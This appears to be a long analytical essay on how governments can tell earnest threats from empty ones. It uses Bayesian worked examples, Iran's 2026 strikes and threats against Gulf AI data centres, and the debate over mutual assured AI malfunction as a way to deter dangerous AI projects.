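### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government receives a short written warning from a rival and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is earnest. In 1,000 such cases, 200 warnings would be earnest and 800 would be for show.

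The rival's leader then repeats the threat on television. Suppose 90 percent of leaders who meant the threat would do this, and 60 percent of those who didn't. That leaves 180 earnest leaders and 480 who are threatening for show, so the chance that the threat is earnest rises from 20 to 27 percent. The count continues in the table.

| New evidence | Likely if earnest | Likely if for show | Earnest cases left | Show cases left | Chance earnest |
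|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televised threat | 90% | 60% | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Same message in private | 70% | 20% | 126 | 96 | 57% |
| Costly preparations | 80% | 10% | 101 | 10 | 91% |

If the leader says nothing in private after the televised threat, the chance that the threat is earnest drops from 27 to 12 percent, lower than before the leader went on television. Leaders who mean their threats stay silent 30 percent of the time and leaders threatening for show 80 percent of the time, which leaves 54 earnest cases and 384 for show.

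Likelihood ratios give the same results with less counting. The starting odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 1.5 for the television threat, 3.5 for the private message and 8 for the preparations gives odds of 10.5 to 1, or a probability of 91 percent. The television threat has the smallest ratio because so many leaders who don't mean it would also make it.

The calculation treats the preparations as certain, but the government may have only a report of them. If such a report would also reach it in 20 percent of the cases where the rival had prepared nothing, the ratio falls from 8 to 3, and the estimate rises from 57 to only about 80 percent. Zlotnick adds that analysts tend to doubt reports that don't fit what they already believe. In 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba had a reason to disbelieve the refugees who claimed to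 have seen them.

### When one campaign produces all the evidence

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In the example, both among leaders threatening for show and among earnest leaders, those who go on television must be no more likely than others in the same group to send private messages or move troops. But a leader running a publicity campaign to frighten a patron might well do all three.

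Suppose that 80 of the 800 leaders threatening for show are running such a campaign, and that they are the only ones of the 800 who make costly preparations. As before, 480 of the 800 go on television, 160 send private messages and 80 make preparations. But now 80 of them do all three, instead of about 10. Since 101 earnest leaders also do all three, the chance that a leader who does so is earnest falls to 56 percent. A government that multiplied the ratios would still put it at 91 percent.

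Zlotnick describes the same difficulty in a real warning problem, in which a large country threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The move is strong evidence of a planned invasion if the alternative is peace. But after weeks of warnings and military alerts, the only plausible alternative is that the large country is applying extreme pressure without meaning to invade, and it would move troops for that too. The move is then about equally likely under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Zlotnick says experienced analysts know this problem well, because evidence that arrives near the climax of a crisis often looks ambiguous at the time and obvious afterwards.

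A government can judge a threat more accurately by treating the whole campaign behind it as one piece of evidence and asking how likely a leader who was only threatening for show would be to run such a campaign. It can also look for evidence that the campaign's organisers don't control or would rather hide, such as a finance ministry's private complaint about the cost of a mobilisation.

Evidence also becomes less reliable over time, because governments change their minds. A private threat made in January may not reflect what a leader intends in March. Some events change a leader's intentions instead of revealing them. A televised threat may make retreat more embarrassing, and a patron's promise of support may make an attack less risky. For such events, Zlotnick suggests supposing that the odds were even beforehand and directly estimating what they would be now.

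Nobody can look up these ratios, so two careful analysts may choose different ones. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, by analysts who applied the method to three problems, reports that their results were least satisfying for the Middle East, the most complex of the three. The arithmetic is most useful for showing which judgement a conclusion depends on. In the example, someone who doubts the 91 percent should first question the claim that only a tenth of leaders threatening for show would make costly preparations.

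### Leaders who are inconsistent on purpose

Most of these signs depend on a leader behaving differently when she means a threat. Some leaders try to hide that difference. Under what Nixon called the madman theory, a leader who seems irrational can make others believe threats that no sensible person would carry out. In 2025, President Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the government's approach to tariffs as "strategic uncertainty".

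If a leader makes extreme threats whether or not he means them, the likelihood ratio of his words moves towards 1, meaning that they become weaker evidence of his intentions. The same applies to his hesitations. When Trump was asked in June 2025 whether he would strike Iran, he replied, "I may do it, I may not do it," and later ordered the strike. It would have been wrong to read his answer as reluctance, or to take every fierce statement he made about tariffs at face value. Seden Akcinaroglu, a political scientist, told the German broadcaster DW that it is "extremely challenging" to verify whether Trump's threats are empty.

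Trump's actions may still show a pattern. *មនុស្សឆ្កួតវាយបកវិញ* (roughly "The madman strikes back"), a 2026 essay, argues that he plays the madman against weaker countries but backs off when he faces stronger ones or when markets fall. He paused the tariffs of April 2025 within a week and dropped his demands for Greenland, but he removed Venezuela's president by force and went to war with Iran. An adversary could therefore judge his threats better by its own strength and the state of the markets than by his tone. But the essay identified this pattern in hindsight from a few cases, and Trump has a reason to break it because he knows that people mock him for backing down.

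The statistical evidence on madman strategies is mostly unfavourable. *Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus 2019) used news reports to measure which leaders had reputations for madness, and tested whether such a reputation helped them coerce others. The reputation made leaders worse at deterring challenges in general. It sometimes hurt them in crises too, though it may have helped under certain conditions. McManus later corrected a coding error, which changed all the main results slightly but left most of the conclusions standing. The abstract of *Madman or Mad Genius* argues that such studies underestimate the strategy's benefits abroad, but that leaders who try it face significant obstacles at home.

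McManus measured whether foreigners thought a leader was mad, not whether he was inconsistent on purpose. A leader can be unpredictable without convincing anyone that he is irrational. Seitz and Talmadge think this is true of Trump, whose retreats when markets fell showed that he still cares about costs. Secrecy may also matter. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) suggests that Trump does openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret, and a leader who announces that he is acting crazy reveals that it is an act.

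McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem, and Seitz and Talmadge make a similar argument. A threat works only if the adversary expects to be safe when it complies. Seitz and Talmadge borrow Reid Pauly's example of a police officer who says, "Stop, though I may decide to shoot anyway." In 2026, Iran's leaders had twice come under attack during negotiations, so they could believe every American threat and still see little reason to give way.

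### Ignoring an earnest threat and yielding to an empty one

A government can ignore a threat that turns out to be serious, or give up something valuable to avoid an attack that was never coming. It can't avoid both risks entirely, so it needs to compare the damage each mistake would do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that yielding loses the adversary 10 whether or not the threat is earnest, and that ignoring an earnest threat loses it 50. If yielding reliably prevents the attack, the adversary should yield whenever the chance that the threat is earnest exceeds 20 percent. In the worked example, the televised threat alone would be enough reason to yield, while silence in private would be a reason to stand firm. If yielding loses the adversary 40 instead, it should hold out until the chance exceeds 80 percent, which happens only after the costly preparations.

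Those thresholds rise if the adversary doesn't trust the speaker. If it expects an earnest leader to attack half the time even after it has complied, yielding prevents only half of the expected damage. When yielding loses it 10, it should then yield only if the chance that the leader is in earnest is at least 40 percent, instead of 20. This is one way deliberate inconsistency can backfire, because a less trusted leader has to seem more likely to be in earnest to get the same concession.

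Yielding to an empty threat can also lead to more threats. If rivals learn that a televised speech is enough to win concessions, more leaders with no intention of fighting will give one. Suppose the share of bluffing leaders who go on television rises from 60 to 90 percent, the same as the share of serious leaders who do. The adversary then learns nothing from the speech, and its estimate of the chance that the threat is real stays at 20 percent. The adversary will also struggle to learn from experience, since a government that yields rarely discovers whether the threat was real.

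Ignoring threats can look like good judgement for a long time. Zlotnick notes that next week usually resembles this week, so an analyst who always predicts no attack will nearly always be right, but will miss the attack when it comes. An analyst who raises the alarm at every threat will also be of little use by then, because nobody will be listening.

A government may believe a threat and still not yield. Baer and Brown (2026) warn in *Unstrategic Ambiguity* that keeping an adversary guessing can make it anxious, and that it may then act first to prevent something it has only imagined. An empty threat can therefore start a war that the government making it never intended to fight.

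Governments can often respond to a threat without yielding to it. After the American operation in Venezuela, Denmark took Trump's renewed interest in Greenland more seriously and strengthened its defences there, but did not give way. Such measures waste some money if the threat is empty, and they make an attack harder if it is earnest. A government can therefore take them when it is much less certain that the threat is earnest than it would need to be to surrender territory.

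## Who has threatened AI projects, and whom were they addressing?

An AI project is any effort to build advanced AI, including its data centres, chips, staff and models. Data centres are the easiest part to threaten because they are huge, expensive and hard to hide. Iran attacked several in 2026 during its war with the United States and Israel, and threatened to attack more.

### Drones first, threats later

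On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. Drones hit two of them directly in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near the third in Bahrain, according to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026). The attack disrupted banking, ride-hailing and payment services for more than a day, according to Tarre's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026), but the disruption stayed local. Amazon arranges its services so that other sites can take over when one fails.

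Iran's Fars News Agency said afterwards that the strike on Bahrain was deliberate and was carried out because of the support such centres gave the enemy's military. That motive is believable, because Fortune (2026) reported that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. But if the drone only landed nearby, Fars may have been claiming a near miss as a success.

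The public threats that followed were about other things. President Trump had threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz. A spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, threatened in return to strike energy sites, information technology systems and desalination plants across the region. DW reported that on 23 March Fars quoted an unnamed source who said this warning had forced Trump to back down. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of the month Trump had moved his deadline to 6 April. Whatever the reason for the delay, Fars could present it to Iranians as a victory won by a threat addressed to Washington.

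The Guards also threatened companies. They named 18 technology firms as "legitimate targets", among them Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). A day after one threat, Bahrain's interior ministry blamed Iran for a fire at an unnamed company's facility, which Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* identified as Amazon's. The Guards said they had warned they would attack American technology companies if assassinations continued, and promised to punish the companies on their list "much more severely" if there were more killings. Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reported that they also said, without offering evidence, that Amazon was preparing to leave the region. This claim suggests they hoped to frighten companies away as well as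 influence Washington and Israel.

Iran's claims about what it hit are not reliable. On 2 April it said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and the authorities there denied that anything had happened. Dubai wants foreign companies to feel safe, so its denial isn't conclusive either.

### The threat to Stargate

In early April the Guards' spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a data centre campus south of Abu Dhabi that G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners at an estimated cost of more than $30 billion. He said that if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants, Israel's energy and communications infrastructure and similar companies in the region with American shareholders would face "complete and utter annihilation". Tarre notes that the Guards had named companies before, but this was the first time they had singled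 out one facility.

The campus was still under construction, so destroying it would not have shut down any working AI. It would have ruined an investment that mattered to the Emirates, OpenAI and several large American companies, any of which might ask Trump to spare the power plants.

Whether the United States then did what Zolfaghari had warned against depends partly on what counts as an attack on a power plant. Iran's deputy energy minister said later in April that American and Israeli forces had targeted more than 2,000 points in the country's electricity infrastructure, according to Anadolu Agency's *Over 2,000 sites targeted in US-Israeli attacks on Iran’s power infrastructure* (2026). But his count covered the whole spring campaign, including the weeks before the video, and a "point" could be a substation or a stretch of cable. No attack on Stargate had been confirmed as of 7 April,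 and the two sides reached a ceasefire that month.

Heavy fighting resumed in July, and the United States had probably crossed Zolfaghari's line by then. American aircraft were hitting energy sites by 17 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *US strikes bridges and collapses a tower at a key port* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that Iranian state television had reported a strike on an electricity and desalination plant on the southern coast. The Guards said the United States also attacked Darkhovin, an unfinished nuclear power plant, on 20 July. Both reports of attacks on plants came from Iran, but on 22 July Trump openly promised to destroy a bridge or power plant every time Iran fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Oman Observer's *Trump vows tit-for-tat strikes on Iran power plants* (2026).

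Iran responded by attacking a different data centre. On 21 July the Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain in reply to the attack on Darkhovin, Kamiar (2026) reported in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites there, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. But Amazon's Bahrain service had already been down since the earlier attacks, and its status page showed no new disruption, BTW Media reported.

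Work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued. In early September its developer still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts of computing capacity before the end of the year. Fattah and colleagues list no attack on the campus.

Iran only partly carried out its April threat. In July, after an attack on a power plant, the Guards struck American technology in the region as they had threatened, but on a far smaller scale and at a site where there was little left to disrupt. They did not hit Stargate, the target they had named. They may have spared the campus because it would give Iran no leverage once destroyed. They may also have doubted that they could hit it, or not wanted to provoke the Emirates further.

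### Rezaei on CNN

In August Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guards from 1981 to 1997, became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security post. In an interview CNN broadcast on 30 November, he said that if the United States restarted the war, "this time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers".

Rezaei was vague about what would count as restarting the war. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, took him to mean any new military strikes. But American forces were still blockading Iran's ports and carrying out what Washington called limited or defensive strikes, and the night before the broadcast they announced that they had destroyed an Iranian drone boat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war*. On Cook's reading, Iran would have had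 a reason to attack almost at once. Ackerman (2026), in *Iran To Trump*, suspects that Rezaei meant bombing on a larger scale than these strikes. The vagueness suits Rezaei, because he can overlook a small attack without seeming to retreat, while Trump can't be sure how large an attack Iran would tolerate.

Rezaei was clearer about the targets, which were American companies' data centres in the Middle East, many of them still under construction, along with communications infrastructure and oil companies. When CNN's interviewer asked whether Iran would attack American territory, he replied that it didn't need to, because the heart of the American economy was "right under our feet".

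He predicted that the attacks would cause an economic crisis worse than the one in 1929, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. He said that American capital markets would collapse and that every family in the country would have its investments and wealth affected.

The direct losses from attacks on data centres would be much too small to cause the crash Rezaei predicts. Stargate UAE's estimated cost of $30 billion is about a twentieth of what the largest cloud companies were expecting to invest worldwide in 2026, and only three of Amazon's 39 cloud regions are in the Middle East. The attacks in March caused local outages. For Rezaei's prediction to come true, investors would have to panic about AI in general, or Gulf funding would have to stop. The second is conceivable, since state-backed funds in the region are significant backers of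 OpenAI and Anthropic. But an Iranian campaign that also hit oil companies could cause a crash even without the attacks on data centres.

### Whom did he want to reach?

Only the White House could decide to resume the war, so the condition was presumably meant for Trump. But Rezaei made it harder for Trump to comply by saying that Trump lacked the courage to admit defeat and "does not have the essence of a true leader", and by insisting that Washington accept Iran's existing terms for peace. Judging by Kurizaki's model of private threats, someone who only wanted to restrain Trump would probably have done better to let him hold back quietly. Rezaei could have replied privately to a letter from Vice President Vance, but he said he had left it unanswered because Trump had torn up the agreement that Vance signed in June.

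The choice of CNN suggests that he also wanted to reach ordinary Americans. The White House had little to learn from the threat itself, because Rezaei had made much the same one seven weeks earlier on Iran's English-language state channel, in Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). Two days later the channel followed it with *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), about the data centres, AI sites and undersea cables that Iran could put at risk. So the message was rehearsed, unlike Obama's remark about Syria. Repeating it on CNN brought it to people who don't watch Iranian television, and the line about family investments gave them a reason to care. If enough of them worried about their savings, Trump might hesitate to resume the bombing.

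The repetition could also have been meant to convince Trump that Iran hadn't changed its mind. But the part about family savings makes most sense as an appeal to voters and investors, because Trump didn't need to hear it to understand that Iran might attack American property.

Gulf governments are another likely audience, because the missiles would land on their territory. Rezaei had threatened them openly in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said that "not a single drop" of oil would leave the region if they joined an American campaign of economic pressure on Iran, and that Iran would treat them as enemy states. He was less direct on CNN, but a ruler who has promised investors a safe place for data centres would very likely still recognise the threat. Such a ruler could ask Washington not to resume the war, or refuse to let American forces use local bases.

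By then the Emirates had also begun to protect themselves by quietly revising their plans for the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi project, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried on 11 September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stargate is to occupy one gigawatt of the project. According to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus of ten square miles. The revision need not contradict the developer's claim that the first phase was on schedule, since most of the project was still to come.

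Iran influenced the new plan, but it is unclear how much of that influence came from threats. Drones had hit two data centres in the Emirates in March, and the country might have dispersed the project even if Zolfaghari had never mentioned it. Companies and investors have reacted unevenly. Amazon expanded its plans in Saudi Arabia, and an adviser to data centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were carrying on almost as before while others preferred to wait.

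Rezaei was probably speaking to Iranians too. He wore a Guards uniform, and Iranian media soon reported the interview; Hürriyet Daily News took some of his words from their coverage. Iranians were living with a blockade, inflation and a currency crisis. He told CNN that they blamed the United States and would not surrender, and recalled a saying from sieges of Iranian cities: "We may eat dirt, but we will never give up our land." That saying would do little to frighten Americans with retirement accounts, but a promise that American families would soon share the pain might well please Iranians who had been paying more for food every month.

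We can't tell from any of this whether Rezaei meant the threat, but Iran had already attacked several data centres, so dismissing it as a performance for television would be unwise.

### The Americans who cheered

The threat delighted some Americans. Landymore's *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (2026) described viral posts in which people begged Iran to go ahead, and a few gave the location of a data centre near them. One asked whether Rezaei planned to run for office in the United States in 2028. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) also reported people suggesting their local facilities as alternatives.

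Rezaei had assumed that Americans would see AI data centres as part of their wealth, but many see them as a nuisance. In the November midterm elections, voters supported 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict AI data centres, and polls before the vote found that 57 percent of Americans thought AI was bad for society. People who have opposed a data centre near their homes may not care about losing one in Abu Dhabi.

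Some people may also have misunderstood what he was threatening. TMZ's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens To Attack A.I. Data Centers* (2026) wrongly reported that he meant data centres inside the United States. A speaker who bypasses a government to address its public depends on other people to relay the message, and they can change even basic details such as which country he is threatening to bomb.

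Jokes on social media are weak evidence of what most Americans thought. People who were worried about their savings had less reason to post, and someone who jokes about bombing a data centre doesn't necessarily want a war or a stock market crash. The ballot results are stronger evidence, but only of opposition to data centres. Still, the reaction shows a weakness in Rezaei's approach. For his threat to put pressure on Trump, Americans had to fear the loss and blame him for risking it. The people making jokes didn't seem to fear it, and those who did could just as easily have blamed Iran.

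### Leverage in a war, or a limit on AI?

Another joke was that Iran was "casually threatening to save humanity". It was funny because Iran's threats were all about the war.

| When in 2026 | What would trigger an attack | What Iran threatened to attack |
|---|---|---|
| March | American attacks on power plants | Energy, information technology and desalination across the region |
| Around the start of April | More assassinations | American technology companies in the region |
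| Early April | American attacks on power plants | Stargate UAE and companies with American shareholders |
| October and November | A new American attack on Iran | American data centres and AI sites in the region |

None of these conditions concerns how powerful an AI system may become or how many chips a company may use to train one. The United States could make peace with Iran and then double its AI construction in the Gulf without crossing any of these lines, but it would cross one if it bombed Iran's power plants, even if it had abandoned AI. Iran threatened data centres because they were valuable to its enemy and within reach, much as it threatened oil exports.

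A government trying to stop a rival from building dangerous AI would have to make its threat depend on what AI the rival builds. It might announce that it would disable any project that trained a system beyond some level of capability. Proposals such as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter one another by threatening to disable their rivals' most dangerous AI projects, rely on such threats.

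The choice of targets would differ as well. Rezaei could say that Iran had no need to attack American territory because threatening an expensive building in Abu Dhabi gives it as much leverage as threatening one in Texas. But a government trying to stop a dangerous project would have to disable it wherever the work was going on. Destroying the developers' overseas data centres would achieve little if they could continue the work at home.

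The two purposes are easy to confuse because the damage may look the same. On 3 April the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) suggested that Iran's strategy was to cut off the supply of computing power to American technology companies. An attack on Stargate would have cut off some of that supply, since OpenAI intends to train and run large models there. But Iran never asked anyone to stop building AI. A government that wanted this would have to say so, or its rival wouldn't know how to avoid the attack.

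Iran's attacks are a poor guide to how often a government would carry out a threat meant to stop AI development, because Iran was already at war when it sent the drones. A government that attacked a rival's AI project in peacetime would have to be willing to start a war. The attacks do show that a state will bomb commercial data centres in a third country and that the owners may be unable to prevent it.

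## How could a rival tell which threats against AI projects are earnest?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the best-known plan for deterring dangerous AI projects. A government that received a MAIM threat would have to judge whether it was earnest.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everybody. Either outcome would gravely endanger the state's rivals, so they argue that rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build such a system. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this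 position, because nobody can fully protect a large AI project, and only need to recognise it.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side refrains from attacking because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would attack in response to research, before it had hurt anyone. A rival may find that threat harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear strike.

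The proposal describes an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder clear in advance and to make their readiness to use it common knowledge. Otherwise a government might mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also want governments to use the threat to obtain inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone and don't attack data centres that only run consumer services.

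### The critics and a reply

MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the government making the threat must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble with all three.

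Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Abecassis objects that this leaves very little time to respond if the process runs quickly. A rival could also approach the line in small steps. Suppose AI does 60 percent of a laboratory's research one year, 80 percent the next and 95 percent the year after. No single step looks worth a war, and nobody can say exactly when the research became fully automated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI coding agents already had a crucial role in AI engineering by October 2026.

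A government can't easily forbid only dangerous AI progress. A model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its developers wanted it for. Developers often fail to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government has to judge which progress is dangerous with less information than the developers have.

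Wildeford and Delaney raise similar doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country might conceal an AI project or spread it over many sites. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will track American projects closely, because American laboratories probably aren't secure enough to prevent it. But even good intelligence may not establish how dangerous a project is. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted like missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments with the same information could disagree about who is ahead.

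Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. MAIM relies on a threat to make the rival accept inspectors, but without inspectors the government can't tell whether the rival has crossed the line that is supposed to trigger the attack. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival admits inspectors, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

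The critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Abecassis expects it to delay a determined country rather than stop it. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going. The political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The attacker would also risk severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney recall that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

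These doubts affect military planning, but they also make threats less credible. If an attack would achieve little and provoke a strong response, a leader has less reason to carry out her threat, and her rival can work this out. Wildeford and Delaney worry that Washington could mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff. Even if Washington believed the threat, it might refuse to negotiate because American politicians could portray an agreement as giving in to blackmail.

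In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence doesn't require a precise red line set in advance. A government can start with an ambiguous one and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks fail, its first, limited acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to act on something as vague as "artificial general intelligence" would be useless, but they think an intelligence recursion is a workable line because, in most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

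A vague threat can make a rival more cautious, since many vague threats have deterred people. But the rival might be cautious about a threat that its author never meant to carry out, so its caution doesn't show that it can tell which threats are earnest. A vague threat also gives the rival little evidence for judging whether it is earnest or empty. The rival could learn from limited sabotage, but only if it notices the sabotage and connects it with something it did.

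A rival could also judge a threat by how likely any government would be to go to war over AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways that a race for AGI might lead to a preventive war. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but higher for a state trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than for one trying to prevent a rival's. The newsletter Import AI quotes the paper as finding the odds highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages.

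If they are right, a rival should start by assuming that a threat of war over AI is probably not earnest, and take it somewhat more seriously if it comes from a country that already has AGI. Discussions of MAIM usually assume the reverse, that the country that is behind threatens the leader. But covert sabotage is less drastic than war, so it may be likely even if war is unlikely.

### Why the usual signs are weaker for AI

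The best evidence on how to recognise an earnest threat comes from disputes over troops, missiles and territory. We can only infer that it applies to AI, and decades may pass before any archive shows how a government judged a threat to its AI research.

Some signs that a threat is earnest should also work fairly well for threats against AI projects, such as the threat being repeated in private or adopted by the ministers who would have to carry it out. Precise wording and visible preparations will probably be less helpful.

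Kennedy forbade ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba, and six weeks later he had photographs of them. A leader who wants to forbid dangerous AI can't name anything as specific and observable. The table compares some possible thresholds, based on rough judgements.

| Possible threshold | Would the rival know what to avoid? | Could outsiders see a crossing? |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI" | No, because people disagree about what counts | Hardly |
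| Fully automated AI research | Roughly, but automation arrives by degrees | Perhaps, with good spies or inspectors |
| More than a set number of advanced chips at one site | Yes | Often, because large data centres are hard to hide |
| A factory for advanced chips | Yes | Usually |

MIRI favours the lines in the lower half of the table, at chip manufacturing or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but they would also hold back much harmless AI. Threats to enforce them may also be harder to believe, because a government that would fight to stop an imminent superintelligence might not fight over a data centre that could be running a shopping service.

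In older disputes, vague wording was slight evidence that a threat was for show. It will be weaker evidence in threats against AI projects, because leaders who do plan to act don't know where the danger begins and will often be vague too. A precise red line is better evidence than it was in older disputes that officials have done serious work, but a leader who is bluffing can order the same work.

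Other audiences make it harder for a rival to tell whether a threat is earnest, because a leader can benefit from their reactions without ever carrying out an attack. Voters may reward a candidate for sounding tough on foreign AI. Investors may hesitate to finance a data centre that somebody has threatened to bomb, and the government hosting it may change its plans, as the Emirates did after Iran's attacks. AI companies at home might welcome a threat that slows a foreign competitor.

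A leader may even benefit from a threat she doesn't intend to carry out, because of the precautions her rival takes against it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a country racing towards superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its project against sabotage, leaving less for research, even if the sabotage never came. They count this as an advantage of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), but it is also a reason to make a threat for show. Such a threat is aimed at the rival itself, so a rival that checks only whether threats are meant for voters or allies would miss it.

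Companies can make it harder to tell which threats are earnest, both as an audience for threats and through their own statements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power. Analysts who see companies this way might also mistake a chief executive's talk of crushing foreign competitors for a government threat.

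### Air strikes and cyber operations

A country preparing to bomb a distant data centre has to move aircraft, crews and fuel, and satellites may see them. Cyber operations can need much less visible preparation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of them leave few signs even after they have begun. They also note that the results of training an AI model are hard to predict, so its developers may blame the damage on bad luck.

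A hypothetical government receives a threat against its AI project and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the threat is earnest. In 1,000 such cases, 200 threats would be earnest and 800 would be for show. The government watches for a month and sees no preparations to carry out the threat.

| | Threat of an air strike | Threat of a cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing no preparations if the threat is earnest | 20% | 90% |
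| Chance of seeing none if it is for show | 90% | 95% |
| Earnest cases left | 40 | 180 |
| Show cases left | 720 | 760 |
| Chance earnest after seeing none | 5% | 19% |

If the threat was to send bombers, a quiet month lets the government cut its estimate that the threat is earnest from 20 to about 5 percent. The estimate hardly changes for a threat to use hackers, because an earnest attacker would look almost as quiet as someone who was bluffing.

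Visible preparations are also weaker evidence in the cyber case. With the same numbers, signs of an air strike would raise the estimate to 67 percent, but signs of a cyber operation would raise it only to 33 percent. As Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise, intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, so an intruder in a laboratory's network may have nothing to do with the threat.

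Governments often make threats without saying how they would attack. If half of earnest governments would use aircraft and half would use hackers, a rival would see no preparations 55 percent of the time on average. If it would see none 90 percent of the time from governments threatening for show, a month without visible preparations lowers the estimated chance that a threat is earnest from 20 to about 13 percent. When a leader promises only to "stop" a project, her rival can therefore take much less reassurance from empty runways than if she had threatened an air strike.

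An earnest government can also have trouble proving that it would carry out a threatened cyberattack. It can keep bombers at a forward base as a costly signal, but if it shows the rival how it would break into a network, the rival will fix the vulnerability. It could carry out a small act of sabotage as a demonstration, but this fails if the rival mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a clandestine cyberattack had already weakened it.

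Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter even if the victim can't identify the attacker, because the risk of sabotage is itself discouraging. That seems right for a country deciding whether to begin a very expensive project, but it doesn't help one that has already received several threats and wants to know which to take seriously.

Secrecy probably weakens audience costs as well. Voters can see whether their leader has bombed a data centre but not whether she has ordered covert sabotage, so she can abandon the sabotage and hint that she went ahead with it. A public promise to act covertly should therefore bind her less than a promise to act openly.

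### Two imagined threats

Suppose a candidate says in a televised debate three weeks before an election that she will never let a rival country finish training its next big AI model. The rival learns that she thinks the promise will win votes, or at least won't lose any, but it learns very little about whether she would keep it. She has probably not seen the secret intelligence or the military options, and she would have reason to make the promise whether or not she meant it.

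The promise is also too vague to show the rival how to comply. "Next big model" could mean a weapons programme or a new version of a popular chatbot, so the only sure way to comply would be to stop training large models altogether. Yet the rival would be wrong to ignore her. When training ends, the rival's developers will probably announce the new model, and reporters will ask why she let it happen. If the experience of Kennedy and Obama is any guide, she may end up defending the line in office.

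The rival should find out whether the candidate or her advisers say the same thing in private, and what they mean by a big model. If she wins, it should ask whether the officials who would carry out the threat adopt it, and whether her voters still care. It would also help to know how her opponent responds. If both candidates make the promise, the next government may take it up whoever wins, although both may just be courting the same voters.

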